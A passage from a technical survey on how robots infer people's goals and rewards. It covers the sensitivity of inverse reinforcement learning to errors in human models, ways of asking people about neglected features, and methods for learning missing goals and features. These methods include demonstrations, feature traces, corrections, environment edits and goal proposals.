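This supports the common practice of modeling people as noisily rational. With enough data, a robot that assumes β = 1 for a person whose true β is 3 still ranks her preferences correctly. Her clumsiness therefore doesn't stop the robot from eventually learning what she prefers, as long as she still takes her best actions most often.

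The other modelling errors are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models tolerates a wrong description of how actions change the world, such as a robot's map that is missing an obstacle. The models also don't tolerate a wrong discount rate, which is how quickly a reward loses value with delay. A robot makes this error when it treats a short-sighted person as far-sighted. The discount rate result surprised Skalse and Abate, because designers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

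These theorems require exact equivalence and unlimited data, but a slightly wrong discount rate will presumably lead to only a slightly wrong reward. The negative results can also disappear when the robot considers fewer rewards. For example, if every candidate rewards just one particular step, the discount rate no longer affects which behaviour is best. A list of places to reach comes close to this case, but weighing a cup's height against its distance from a laptop does not, so a wrong model of how people plan could do more harm there.

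The theorems also assume that the true reward is among the robot's candidates. A model that tolerates every error in β still gives the wrong answer when the person's goal is missing.

### How far a small error can shift the inferred goal

Robots never have a perfect model of people, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) found that small errors in the model can in theory cause large errors in the reward, but usually did not in its experiments.

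Their negative result applies to any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded demonstrations. They show that a person's behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the robot's model in every situation, and the robot could still infer that person's reward with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

Hong and colleagues use an artificial example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the robot sees a single choice. If her preference lies in one extreme range, she is a billion times more likely than the model expects to pick a number within a tiny interval around that choice. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts, but it contains the only evidence the robot has. They consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded data.

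Their positive result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the probability of each action has to vary smoothly with the reward, with a single peak. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding must not cause her to choose vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

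where c measures how sharply peaked these probabilities are. The divergence is the same Kullback-Leibler measure as in Berk's theorem, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Halving the error in the model then halves the upper limit on the error in the reward.

They also derive limits for particular biases. If the person's discount rate is γ\* and the robot assumes γ, the divergence is at most

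2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ\*)]

With four actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 40, which is too high to guarantee much. The formula is more useful for showing that the same error in the discount rate can matter more when people plan far ahead.

The experiments are more encouraging than the formula, because small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward in both settings that Hong and colleagues tested. The first was a set of three grid worlds with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a direction the person hadn't chosen. The second was Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was, which is a form of goal inference.

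The researchers then recorded ten people playing the game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were skilled could conclude that they wanted to land where they crashed. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' pooled recordings, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal player to produce models of increasing accuracy. More accurate models gave smaller errors in the inferred pad position.

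This supports the idea that better models of people give better inferences, but the test was fairly easy because all the models lay on a direct path between skilled play and the players' real behaviour. A designer who corrects one bias and overlooks another might not improve the inference so steadily.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more pessimistically that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. The disagreement is partly about how to measure an error. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers that define two rewards. Skalse and Abate object that multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it far on that measure without changing the behaviour it leads to, while a very small reward is close to its negative, which calls for the opposite behaviour. They therefore remove differences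 that don't affect the ranking of behaviours, including overall scale, before measuring the distance between rewards.

They also object to Hong and colleagues' assumption that exactly one reward fits the data best, because several usually fit equally well, and they consider strong log-concavity too obscure to rely on. Hong and colleagues concede that some simple navigation tasks violate it, and warn that a robot could make catastrophic inferences in such a task without any sign of a problem.

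I think Skalse and Abate are right about what a robot can guarantee, and their measure is better suited to learning feature weights. But Hong and colleagues' experiments are closer to inferring one place from a person's movements, where a small error in the model seems less likely to change the answer. Experiments with people on real robots that vary one modelling error at a time are still missing.

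### What ordinary assumptions and questions add

Some of the assumptions a robot needs are uncontroversial. People usually move toward what they want, keep the same goal for at least a few seconds, and keep the same habits from trip to trip. The first assumption rules out the case of the woman who always does what she hates, and the robot needs the other two for most of the comparisons in the table.

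More detailed assumptions can also help, if they are right. In simulated tests, *Human irrationality* compared a robot that knew which bias a person had with one that always assumed noisy rationality with β = 10. Using the wrong model hurt the inference much more than the person's bias did. Some researchers have built models of people who discount the future unevenly or avoid risk, and others have tried to learn the biases from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that learning biases separately from the reward has faced significant practical problems. They expect every model of people to contain some error, except perhaps in very narrow tasks.

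The robot can often find the cause more easily by asking the person. After the woman's four steps south, the robot with a reserve hypothesis gave 46% to A, 2% to B and 53% to "none of these". Suppose it asks whether she is going to A, and people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If she says yes, A rises to 94%, and the remaining possible causes are clumsiness, an obstacle, a missing feature or a different way of planning. If she says no, "none of these" rises to 93%, compared with 81% if the robot had watched two more steps south instead. The remaining possible causes are then a change of goal or a missing goal, and asking about B would help to separate them.

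An answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. Someone who always says the opposite of what she means would give the same answers as an honest person with opposite wants. Assuming that people usually answer honestly solves this, and the assumption is safe for a question like "Are you going to A?" People are less reliable when asked how much they value things. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change people's answers about their values.

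### Asking about one feature at a time

*Robots That Know What to Ask* applies this to a person teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup. She wants the arm to keep the cup upright, low over the table, and away from the laptop and people. It is hard to attend to all of this at once, so in her demonstrations the cup passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot may conclude that she doesn't care about the laptop, when she was only concentrating on other things.

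A single β cannot show which feature is responsible, so the method gives each feature its own. The probability of a movement τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i · θ_i · φ_i(τ))

where φ_i is the total for feature i, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how closely she attended to it while demonstrating. Only the product β_i · θ_i affects the probability. If it is near zero, the robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care or wasn't paying attention. This is a small practical case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

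The method, called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, has four steps:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that someone carefully controls should vary little.
2. It compares each variance with the two simulated reference distributions described earlier, for attended and ignored features.
3. It names the features that she probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
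4. It learns the weights from all the demonstrations together, but trusts each set mainly for the features the person was attending to.

To build the reference distributions, the researchers simulated people with every combination of attended and ignored features. Each simulated person gave 20 demonstrations, with β_i set to 80 for attended features and 0 for ignored ones. They then drew 10 demonstrations at random and measured their variance, repeated this 500 times, and fitted a curve to the results.

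The robot considers every set of features the person might have neglected, which is 16 sets for four features. For each set, it multiplies a starting probability by the likelihoods of the observed variances, then picks the most probable set. For example, if the observed variance in laptop distance is ten times as likely among people who ignore the laptop as among people who attend to it, and the robot starts with even odds, it becomes 91% sure that the person neglected the laptop. The multiplication assumes that the variances are independent once the robot knows which features the person attended to, but real features are often correlated.

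In the last step, β_i has a low value for the neglected features and a high value for the rest when the robot interprets the original demonstrations. The values are swapped for the new demonstrations. If she now keeps a consistent distance from the laptop, the robot learns that she cares about that distance. If the distance still varies when she is thinking about it, she is probably indifferent to it.

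In simulation, a person gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four features, then up to five more. The method did better than robots that asked about random features, whichever single feature the person ignored. It also did better when the person ignored two, though the size of the gain varied. When the ignored feature was height over the table, the robot performed well even before asking, because paths that were good for the other three features also tended to stay low.

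They then added four irrelevant features, the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removed those that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary. The method still matched or beat asking random questions. But the simulated people followed the same formula that the robot used to learn from them, so these tests reveal little about errors in the robot's model of people.

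### What happened with real people

Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm, giving 216 demonstrations in total. Each person taught it in three ways: the robot only requested a demonstration, it first showed the movement it would make, or it named the feature it was uncertain about, with an experimenter reading the explanation aloud. That feature was distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other.

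The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed starting set and measured how much the learned behaviour improved on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the robot did before the demonstration | Change in performance | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only requested it | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its planned movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

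Naming the feature led to significantly better learning than either alternative (p < 0.001). Differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some people who preferred seeing the movement said it gave them something concrete to correct, but they often misidentified what the robot had got wrong.

The improvement is only about 2% of the scale, and most of it seems to come from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without that weighting, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation still matters, because without it the robot has no good reason to assume that the person was attending to that feature.

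People also interpreted the explanation differently. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept the cup as far away as possible. Others showed what they considered a safe working distance, which brought the cup closer than before. In the task about people, the spread in the distance mentioned in the explanation rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with the explanation. This is a problem for a method that treats variation as a sign that a person neglected the feature. The researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour, or first asking whether the feature matters.

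The explanation in the study always named the right feature, so the results don't show how well the robot detects neglect in real people. The researchers also told participants in advance that all four features mattered, so nobody had a reason to be indifferent to any of them.

The method also needs a list of candidate features from the start, written by a designer or suggested by a language model. If the person is keeping the cup away from her body and the robot has no feature for that distance, the features it can measure may all vary widely. The robot might then ask her about the laptop, and she would give new demonstrations unrelated to the problem. To fix the problem, she would have to teach the robot the missing feature.

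## Learning the missing goal from the person

A person can teach a robot a missing place, a whole task, or a single feature, such as how close the arm comes to her body. The clues from the previous section help the robot work out which one it needs. If her paths from different starting points end at the same spot, the robot's list of goals probably lacks that place. If she reaches a listed goal by an odd route, the robot probably lacks a feature. If neither explanation fits, as when she tips a cup over a sink, the robot has to learn the whole task.

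A goal that is a place takes the least teaching. In the running example, the woman walks ten metres south and stops. The robot can put that spot, (0, −10), into its distance formula to get an objective for C. One walk is enough if she stopped because she had arrived. But she may have stopped to answer her phone, in which case the robot would add a place she doesn't care about, so it should ask her or wait until she has stopped there more than once. The new goal also has fixed coordinates, so if she was walking to a chair and someone later moves it, the robot will still expect her at the old spot.

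The robot needs complete demonstrations to learn a whole task, because it has to learn how to move as well as where to finish. Short movements are enough to teach it a feature, but the person has to know which aspect of the behaviour she wants to change and be able to show it increasing or decreasing.

### Learning a whole task from demonstrations

Zurek and colleagues call their method Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy. When β is low for every goal on the list, the robot leaves the person in control and asks her for a few demonstrations. It trains a neural network to score movements so that the demonstrations get a low cost, then adds the network to its list. From then on, it compares the new task with the old ones as usual. (How probable the new task should be at the start is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

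The training is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a network in place of a weighted sum of features. The network starts with arbitrary costs. The robot generates movements that would be good under those costs and compares them with the person's. It then changes the network's parameters ψ by

ψ′ = ψ + η · [average of ∇C over the robot's movements − average of ∇C over the demonstrations]

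where ∇C is the direction in which the parameters raise a movement's cost fastest and η is the step size. Each update makes the robot's own movements more expensive and the person's cheaper. The robot repeats this until the movements it generates resemble hers.

Eleven people tested the method by steering a simulated seven-joint arm with a keyboard. They started with a goal on the robot's list, then tried a goal and a pouring task that weren't on it. They gave five demonstrations of each new task and tried both again. The researchers compared the method with unassisted steering and with standard blending, in which the robot's share of control depends on the distance to the predicted goal. Before each task, they showed participants the movement to aim for. They measured error as the squared distance from that movement, effort as the number of key presses, and efficiency as the sum of squared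 speeds.

| Task | Compared with | Error | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal | No help | Lower (p = 0.0013) | Lower (p < 0.0001) | No test reported |
| Both new tasks, before learning | Standard blending | Lower (p = 0.005) | Lower (p = 0.0005) | No overall difference |
| New goal, after learning | No help | No improvement | Lower | No improvement |
| Pouring, after learning | No help | No test reported | Lower | Better |

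Before the robot learned the new goals, people did about as well on the new tasks with the robot as without help, because it left them in control. It did better than standard blending because it didn't pull them toward a wrong goal. Standard blending scored higher on efficiency in the pouring task, but only because it forced people smoothly to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.

Once the robot had learned a new goal, the benefit of its help depended on how hard the task was. People could already steer to a single place fairly accurately, so the help saved key presses but didn't improve accuracy. For such a goal, recording the end point might work as well as training a network on five demonstrations, though the study didn't test this. Pouring also requires turning the cup, and on that task the robot's help both reduced effort and improved efficiency. The reported statistics for effort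 (p < 0.0001) and efficiency (p = 0.0054) seem to pool the two new tasks, so they don't isolate the gain on pouring. Their degrees of freedom fit 44 trials, or 11 people doing two tasks with two methods.

The participants also noticed the difference between a robot that doesn't interfere and one that helps. For the new tasks, they gave low ratings for understanding, ease and usefulness to every method except the one that had learned from them.

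The study had only eleven participants. Ten were men, all were aged 20 to 30, and most had a technical background, so they were unlike many of the people who rely on assistive arms. They did the final tests after demonstrating each task five times, so practice may explain some of the saved effort. The researchers tested only tasks that people had demonstrated, so the results don't show whether the robot could help someone pour into a sink on the other side of the room.

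### Teaching one feature

A network can fit a few demonstrations and still be wrong in other situations. If a woman carries a cup around a laptop, the robot could conclude that she wants to avoid the laptop, keep the cup upright, or follow a curved path. More demonstrations would distinguish between these explanations, but each demonstration takes effort and reflects everything she cares about at once.

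Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, proposed teaching the missing feature separately. Their method has the same name as the paper and works as follows:

1. The person pushes the arm, and a low β shows that none of the robot's features explains the push.
2. The robot asks for feature traces, which are short movements from states where the missing feature is high to states where it is low.
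3. It trains a neural network φ to give each state a value that falls along every trace.
4. It adds φ to its features with a weight of zero.
5. It uses the original push to update the weights, then plans a new movement.

To teach the arm to keep away from a laptop, the person places the hand above the middle of the laptop and leads it outward until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights. To teach it to keep away from her body, she starts with the hand close in front of her and leads it away, farther to the front than to the sides. These traces can teach the robot a new feature, whereas the explanation-guided questions in the previous section could only cover features it already had.

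She never has to put a number on the feature, because the network learns from comparisons. For two states s and s′ on the same trace, with s earlier, the model gives the probability that s has the higher value as

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of this probability. If the network gives both states the same value, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If it gives a value of 2 to a state above the laptop and 0 to one at a comfortable distance, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. A trace with 31 states provides 465 pairs, so ten such traces provide 4,650.

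These pairs only fix the order within each trace. The learned feature could run from 5 down to 4 on one trace and from 1 down to 0 on another, although both start above the laptop. A second loss therefore compares the starting states of different traces with each other, and does the same for the end states. It is lowest when the model gives each state in a pair a 50% probability of having the higher feature value. If a trace has to start where the feature is only half as strong as it can be, the person can indicate this with a rough rating.

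The robot can now use the push it couldn't explain. It calculates how the push would have changed the rest of the movement and compares the features of the changed movement with those of the original plan. The sideways push from the earlier section moved the arm away from the woman's body and happened to lower the cup. Suppose it reduces the total for the new feature, closeness to her body, by 3. With a step size of 0.1, the cost weight on closeness rises from 0 to 0.3, and the robot plans a path farther from her. The robot updates only the weight on the feature that changes most, which Bobu and colleagues take to be the newly learned one, so it doesn't wrongly conclude that she wants the cup lower.

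### How well people can teach features

The researchers first gave the traces themselves, using a real seven-joint arm. They taught it six features, including height above the table, the angle of a coffee cup, and closeness to a laptop or a person. They then compared the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features. For a more complicated feature, which also penalised passing between two objects, the learned version had roughly the right shape but lacked the finer detail.

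Some of the difficulty came from the network's input, which consisted of 27 coordinates for the joints and objects and nine numbers for the hand's orientation. Many of these change together when the arm moves, so a network trained on little data can rely on the wrong ones. The researchers got better results by training on only the positions or only the orientation. An automatic test chose the right set in about 85% of experiments. The robot could also ask the person whether the feature concerns where the hand is or how it is turned.

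They then tested whether learning a feature helped the robot learn the whole reward. In three tasks, the robot knew two features but lacked one that mattered. They compared this approach with deep IRL, which trained a network on demonstrations and also had the known features. The feature-learning method got up to ten traces, and deep IRL got up to ten demonstrations. The demonstrations were longer, so deep IRL had more data points.

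The reward that used a learned feature was closer to the true one at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). It also produced better movements for 100 random pairs of start and end points (p = 0.0001). Its error fell as the number of traces grew, while deep IRL showed no such trend. The test suited the method because the true reward was a weighted sum of features, as the method assumes. But experts carefully chose informative demonstrations, so poor teaching does not explain deep IRL's weakness here.

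Twelve other people then gave traces by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Eleven were men, and all had a technical background. After practising on one feature and seeing what the robot had learned from them, each gave ten traces for the table, the laptop and closeness to a person. Their features were much closer in quality to the experts' than to an untrained network's. The difference between users and experts was not significant (p = 0.0964), but with only twelve people that doesn't show the two groups taught equally well.

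The robot also learned better rewards with these users' features than deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001). But experts supplied the corrections that set the features' weights, so the users showed that they could teach a feature, but not that they could carry out the whole procedure.

Some people could judge their own teaching. Those who taught all three features better than average were more confident than the others that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001). A robot could ask how well the teaching went and request more traces from someone who is unsure.

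Building a whole reward this way is harder. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) started with no features and taught one, two or three. They used up to ten traces for each feature and one to three demonstrations to combine the features, and compared this with deep IRL given up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. With expert traces, the feature method again learned more accurate rewards overall, most clearly with two or three features, but with the twelve users' traces it had no significant advantage. Errors in one new feature matter less when the other features are right, so I would use traces to repair a mostly correct list rather than to build one from nothing.

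The researchers told participants which features to teach, but someone who interrupts a robot at home has to work out for herself what bothers her. She may only know that a movement makes her uncomfortable, and it is hard to guide an arm from "uncomfortable" to "comfortable" along a single dimension. Bobu and colleagues mention this problem and also expect traces to be an awkward way to teach sharp limits, such as a line the arm must never cross.

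### Learning from everyday use

Both methods so far interrupt the person's work to teach the robot. *SARI*, by Jonnavittula and colleagues, can instead learn from ordinary use because people who rely on an assistive arm repeat many tasks. Someone who opens the same fridge every day has already given the robot dozens of examples, although the starting position and exact movement differ each time.

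The robot stores the arm's states and the user's joystick commands from each task. It uses them to train an encoder, a network that turns the start of a new movement into a probability distribution over points in an abstract space. Movements for the same task should map to nearby points. A second network takes the current state and a point from that space and outputs the action the user would probably take. The robot then blends this action with the user's command, and its share of the control depends on the detector described earlier. Its share rises when she reaches for the fridge but stays low the first time she reaches for a cup, so she steers. If she keeps reaching for cups, the robot learns that task too.

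Jonnavittula and colleagues contrast this with Zurek and colleagues' approach, in which the robot stops helping while it collects demonstrations. Jonnavittula and colleagues' robot has no separate teaching phase. It also learns each user's own way of doing a task, such as taking a long route around obstacles. A designer can still give it a head start by adding demonstrations before the first user arrives.

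They ran two user studies with people without disabilities and a pilot with one disabled person. The method matched existing shared-autonomy systems on tasks those systems already covered and did better on new ones. The pilot matters because the participant regularly uses a wheelchair-mounted arm, but one person isn't enough to show how well the method suits people who have other disabilities or use other controls.

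However, the robot never learns an explicit objective. It learns what the user does in a given situation, but not why. If someone moves the fridge or puts a chair in the way, past commands may be a poor guide, whereas a robot with a cost function can plan a new path. The method also gives the robot no named goal to show the user or compare with other goals using Bayes' rule. The method therefore suits an arm that stays in one home but is a poor match for a robot that has to explain its guess.

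### Combining demonstrations, pushes and rankings

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) also uses no list of goals or features, but its robot does learn a reward. The person can guide the arm through the whole task, push it to correct part of a movement, or rank movements she has watched. The robot treats all three as comparisons.

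For a demonstration, the robot makes smoothly bent copies of the person's path and trains its network to score her path above the copies. For a correction, it does the same with only the part she changed, and also trains the network to score that part above the robot's original version. A ranking provides the comparison directly. The robot converts scores into probabilities with the same formula it uses for feature traces, but compares whole movements instead of single states. It then looks for the movement with the highest score.

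This has a drawback when the person makes the same mistake every time. If she always passes too close to the laptop, the robot treats the bent copies that stay farther away as worse and learns her mistake. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach across a table, so all her demonstrations stop short of the goal. She could still rank two movements that reach it, and they suggest using such differences between demonstrations and rankings to find out which kind of input is biased.

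The robot trains three reward networks on the same data and uses their disagreements to choose which two movements to show her for ranking. If two networks predict with certainty that she will prefer movement 1 and the third predicts with certainty that she will prefer movement 2, her answer provides about 0.92 bits of information. It provides none if all three networks agree, or if each gives the two movements equal odds. In simulation, this method worked significantly better than choosing questions at random.

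Fifteen people taught a real robot arm to carry a cup low over a table, keep away from them, or scoop and pour. Five people taught each task, and everyone used four learning methods, giving six inputs to each. For the unified method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. It produced better final movements than adversarial IRL and a method developed for Atari games on all three tasks. It beat behaviour cloning, which imitates the person's actions directly, only on keeping away from people. Participants rated the unified method the best learner of the four. They also marked their goal position at the start of each interaction, so the robot mostly had to learn how to move rather than where to go.

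A separate experiment compared the method with one that uses feature traces. Ten simulated people taught a real arm to stay low over a table, avoid a laptop, or keep a cup upright. Each gave 20 inputs, consisting of one demonstration and 19 corrections. The trace-based method also received ten traces for each missing feature, in addition to the 20 inputs.

| What the robot knew | Unified method compared with feature traces |
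|---|---|
| All relevant features | Equal for the table, worse for the laptop and cup |
| Distance to the goal only | Better on all three tasks |
| No features | Better on all three tasks |

These results don't necessarily contradict Bobu and colleagues' finding that traces beat learning a reward from raw data, because the two groups tested different things. Bobu and colleagues measured errors at thousands of positions across the arm's reach and compared traces with demonstrations alone. Mehta and Losey measured how good the robot's final movement was, and their simulated people could keep correcting it. A robot can get one movement right with a reward that is wrong for positions that movement never reaches. Mehta and Losey's result is therefore a good reason to use corrections for a task that the robot will repeat in much the same form, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the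 room changes. Their simulated people also didn't get tired of making corrections, as real people might.

Another of their simulations shows why a robot shouldn't keep collecting feedback without checking its features. Five hundred simulated people had rewards that combined three features, and each gave one demonstration and ten rankings. A method with all three features learned better than the unified method. When that method lacked one feature, its performance got worse with each additional ranking, because it fit every ranking using only the two features it had. The unified method started without any features and ended up performing better than the method with two.

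Even a robot that learns from scratch needs limits. Mehta and Losey cannot guarantee that a learned reward will keep the arm from swinging toward someone. A designer who knows what the arm must never do can build those limits into the planner, where the person's teaching can't remove them.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

All these methods learn mainly from how the robot moves, and a movement changes many things at once. If a woman drags the arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table's edge, takes a longer path and bends differently. If there is a cup beside the laptop, the robot can't tell which object she wanted it to avoid. Some wishes, such as wanting the robot to keep cups away from laptops, don't concern the arm's motion at all, so no change in its path expresses them.

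Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) proposed keeping the robot's movement fixed and letting the person change the scene, in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. The robot replays the same path while she moves the laptop, until she finds the path acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and path length haven't changed, so only the laptop's new position can explain why she now accepts the path. She makes the edits in extended reality, with a virtual robot that can't spill anything. She can also replace a full cup with an empty one to show that the contents matter.

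Their method, FERRET, builds on feature traces and uses the same kind of comparison loss. Its simplest version describes the scene by each object's type, properties and position relative to the robot's hand. A network gives every object a score, and the feature's value depends mostly on the highest score. Because the positions are relative, moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left has the same effect on the laptop's score as moving the hand 20 centimetres to the right. The robot can therefore learn from either kind of trace.

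The researchers also built two graph networks that connect objects to each other as well as to the hand, so they can represent situations such as an open cup next to a laptop. They compared all three versions with Bobu and colleagues' original method.

When the only task was to avoid a laptop, every method learned the feature from robot traces. From environment edits, only the relational version, which uses the hand-built descriptions, learned it equally well. The graph networks avoided too wide an area, and the original method recognised only small areas directly above the laptop.

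In the more important test, a cup that the arm didn't need to avoid stood beside the laptop. With robot traces, every method learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood, instead of the laptop itself. With edits that moved the laptop away from the cup, the relational version learned something close to the right feature. This is the clearest evidence that edits provide information that moving the arm does not. The other versions received the same edits and did worse, which shows that the robot also has to represent the scene in a suitable way.

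In the third test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. This tested the new networks but not environment edits, because the traces came from moving the robot. The researchers added traces with a closed cup and trained the networks to keep the feature constant along them. The graph networks made almost no errors with the closed cup. The original method learned the same feature for both cups, since it had no information about whether a cup was open.

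Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves and repeated each test with five random seeds. They have not yet studied how other people would use the method, including whether someone annoyed by a robot would think of moving the laptop. A designer also has to enter the objects' types and properties by hand. Edits don't change the robot's motion, so they can't teach speed or posture. Ngui and colleagues therefore present edits as an addition to corrections of the robot, not a replacement.

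### Choosing how to learn

The best teaching method depends on what the person can easily show. If she can name or point to a place, she doesn't need to give demonstrations. If the robot does the right task in the wrong way, a few traces are a better use of her time than repeating the whole task, and edits can help if several objects are close together. Full demonstrations are better for an unfamiliar skill, and learning from everyday use suits tasks she will repeat anyway.

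| Method | Input from the person | Amount of data | What generalises | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a place | One completed trip | One end point, if she confirms it | The same place from any starting point | The robot mistakes a chance stop for the goal |
| Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (Zurek and colleagues) | Demonstrations of the whole task | Five per task | A cost function for later help with the task, not tested in new layouts | The cost function fits the demonstrations but is wrong elsewhere |
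| Feature Expansive Reward Learning (Bobu and colleagues) | Traces from high to low values, plus a correction | About ten traces per feature, fewer for simple ones | The feature across the arm's reach and in combination with others | The person can't show the feature, or nearby objects confuse the robot |
| *SARI* (Jonnavittula and colleagues) | Ordinary joystick use | Grows with each repetition | Similar versions of past tasks | A new task resembles an old one |
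| Unified learning (Mehta and Losey) | Demonstrations, corrections and rankings | Six inputs in the user study, 20 in the comparison with traces | A reward for the task, without predefined features | The person makes the same mistake in all her inputs |
| FERRET (Ngui and colleagues) | Moving objects while the robot's path stays fixed | Small sets of traces, so far only from the researchers | A preference that follows the object to a new position | The robot avoids too wide an area, or the preference concerns its motion |

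## Generating new candidate goals without a fixed list

The methods in the previous section all need the person to teach the robot something. A robot can reduce that work by generating candidate goals itself and checking them against what the person does. If one fits, the person may only have to confirm it.

Most methods of this kind repeat four steps:

1. Propose a few goals that the situation suggests, such as a use for the object in the person's hand.
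2. Weigh each one by how well it explains her behaviour so far.
3. Drop the ones that explain it badly.
4. Watch her next action, update the weights and propose more goals.

Suppose the woman in the running example has taken her four steps south and the robot's list contains only A and B. Its camera shows a bookshelf at (0, −10), straight ahead of her, and a coffee machine at (6, −8), so the robot proposes both as goals. It calculates that her four steps would have a probability of 8.9% if her goal were the bookshelf, 2.8% if it were the coffee machine, and 0.075% if it were A. If all four candidates start out equally probable (an assumption discussed in the next section), the robot now gives the bookshelf 75%, the coffee machine 24% and A less than 1%, and it can drop A and B and keep watching.

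The robot has to replay the whole walk to score each new goal. If it scored the bookshelf only from her fifth step on, it would not be applying the same test that A has just failed.

A particle filter is the standard way to infer a goal with a limited number of guesses. Each guess, or particle, is a goal with a weight. After every action, the filter redraws its guesses in proportion to their weights, so those with low weights tend to disappear. A goal that has disappeared can return only if the robot proposes it again.

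### Guessing a word from a few blocks

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested this scheme as a model of how people guess each other's goals. In its task, Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word from the top down, and observers try to guess the word before it is complete. They know only that it is an English word of three to eight letters. The blocks in each scenario can spell between 145 and 807 words, so working out a plan for every word takes a lot of computation.

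Their method proposes goals based on letters that often occur together. If the latest tower spells "ink", a simple statistical model of letter sequences completes it to "pink" or another common word. If the latest tower doesn't look like part of a word, the method checks whether the person was moving a block out of the way to reach one underneath. If not, it completes a tower chosen at random. In a kitchen, a robot could do the same with steps that often go together, so it would propose making tea when someone boils a kettle.

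Proposals alone go wrong when the next move contradicts them. Suppose the person now puts a T on top of the P. The tower still reads "ink", so "pink" is still an obvious completion. But someone who wanted "pink" would have moved the P onto the tower, and covering it with another block makes that harder. The method notices this by planning how a person would build each proposed word and applying the noisily rational model to her moves. It gives a new proposal the weight

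weight of g = P(g) × P(moves so far | g) / Q(g)

where P(g) is the word's starting probability and Q(g) is the probability that the proposer would suggest it. Dividing by Q(g) stops a goal from gaining weight just because it comes to mind easily. Suppose two words explain the moves equally well and start out equally probable, but the proposer suggests one 80% of the time and the other 10%. In 100 proposals, the first appears about 80 times with a relative weight of 1/0.8, and the second about 10 times with a relative weight of 1/0.1. Both add up to 100.

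A hundred people each watched 8 of 16 scenarios and typed guesses, which they could add or remove as the tower grew. The researchers compared these guesses with three models. The first proposed words and weighed them, the second only proposed them, and the third did exact Bayesian inference over every possible word. The researchers measured similarity by dividing the overlap between two distributions by their union. If people split evenly between "pink" and "sink" while a model gives "pink" 100%, the similarity is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

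| Compared with people's average guesses | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Proposing and weighing, with 2 to 50 guesses at a time | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference over all words | 0.31 |
| Proposing only | 0.30–0.32 |
| One half of the people compared with the other half | 0.44 |

The overall scores are modest evidence, because the differences between the models are small and the researchers tuned the models' settings on the same human guesses. The scenarios in which a move ruled out a tempting word are more convincing. In those scenarios, both the people and the full method were considerably more accurate than the model that only proposed words, so people must have been considering the moves and not just completing the letters.

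For a robot, accuracy matters more than resemblance to people. On average, the full method gave the right word a probability of only 15 to 18%, though this is far better than spreading the probability evenly over hundreds of words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that exact inference was about as accurate but took much more computation. Weighing the guesses also made up for poor proposals. When the proposer completed any tower at random, its guesses alone gave the right word a probability of about 7%, and weighing them raised this to between 12 and 16%.

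In some "garden path" scenarios, the first few moves suggested the wrong word. In one of them, people held on to "atom" and "custom" after the moves had stopped supporting those words. The method made the same mistake when it kept only two guesses. With more guesses, it tended to avoid the mistake because it proposed new words at every step. A robot doesn't need to reproduce this human error, so its designer should have it keep more guesses if the computer can handle them.

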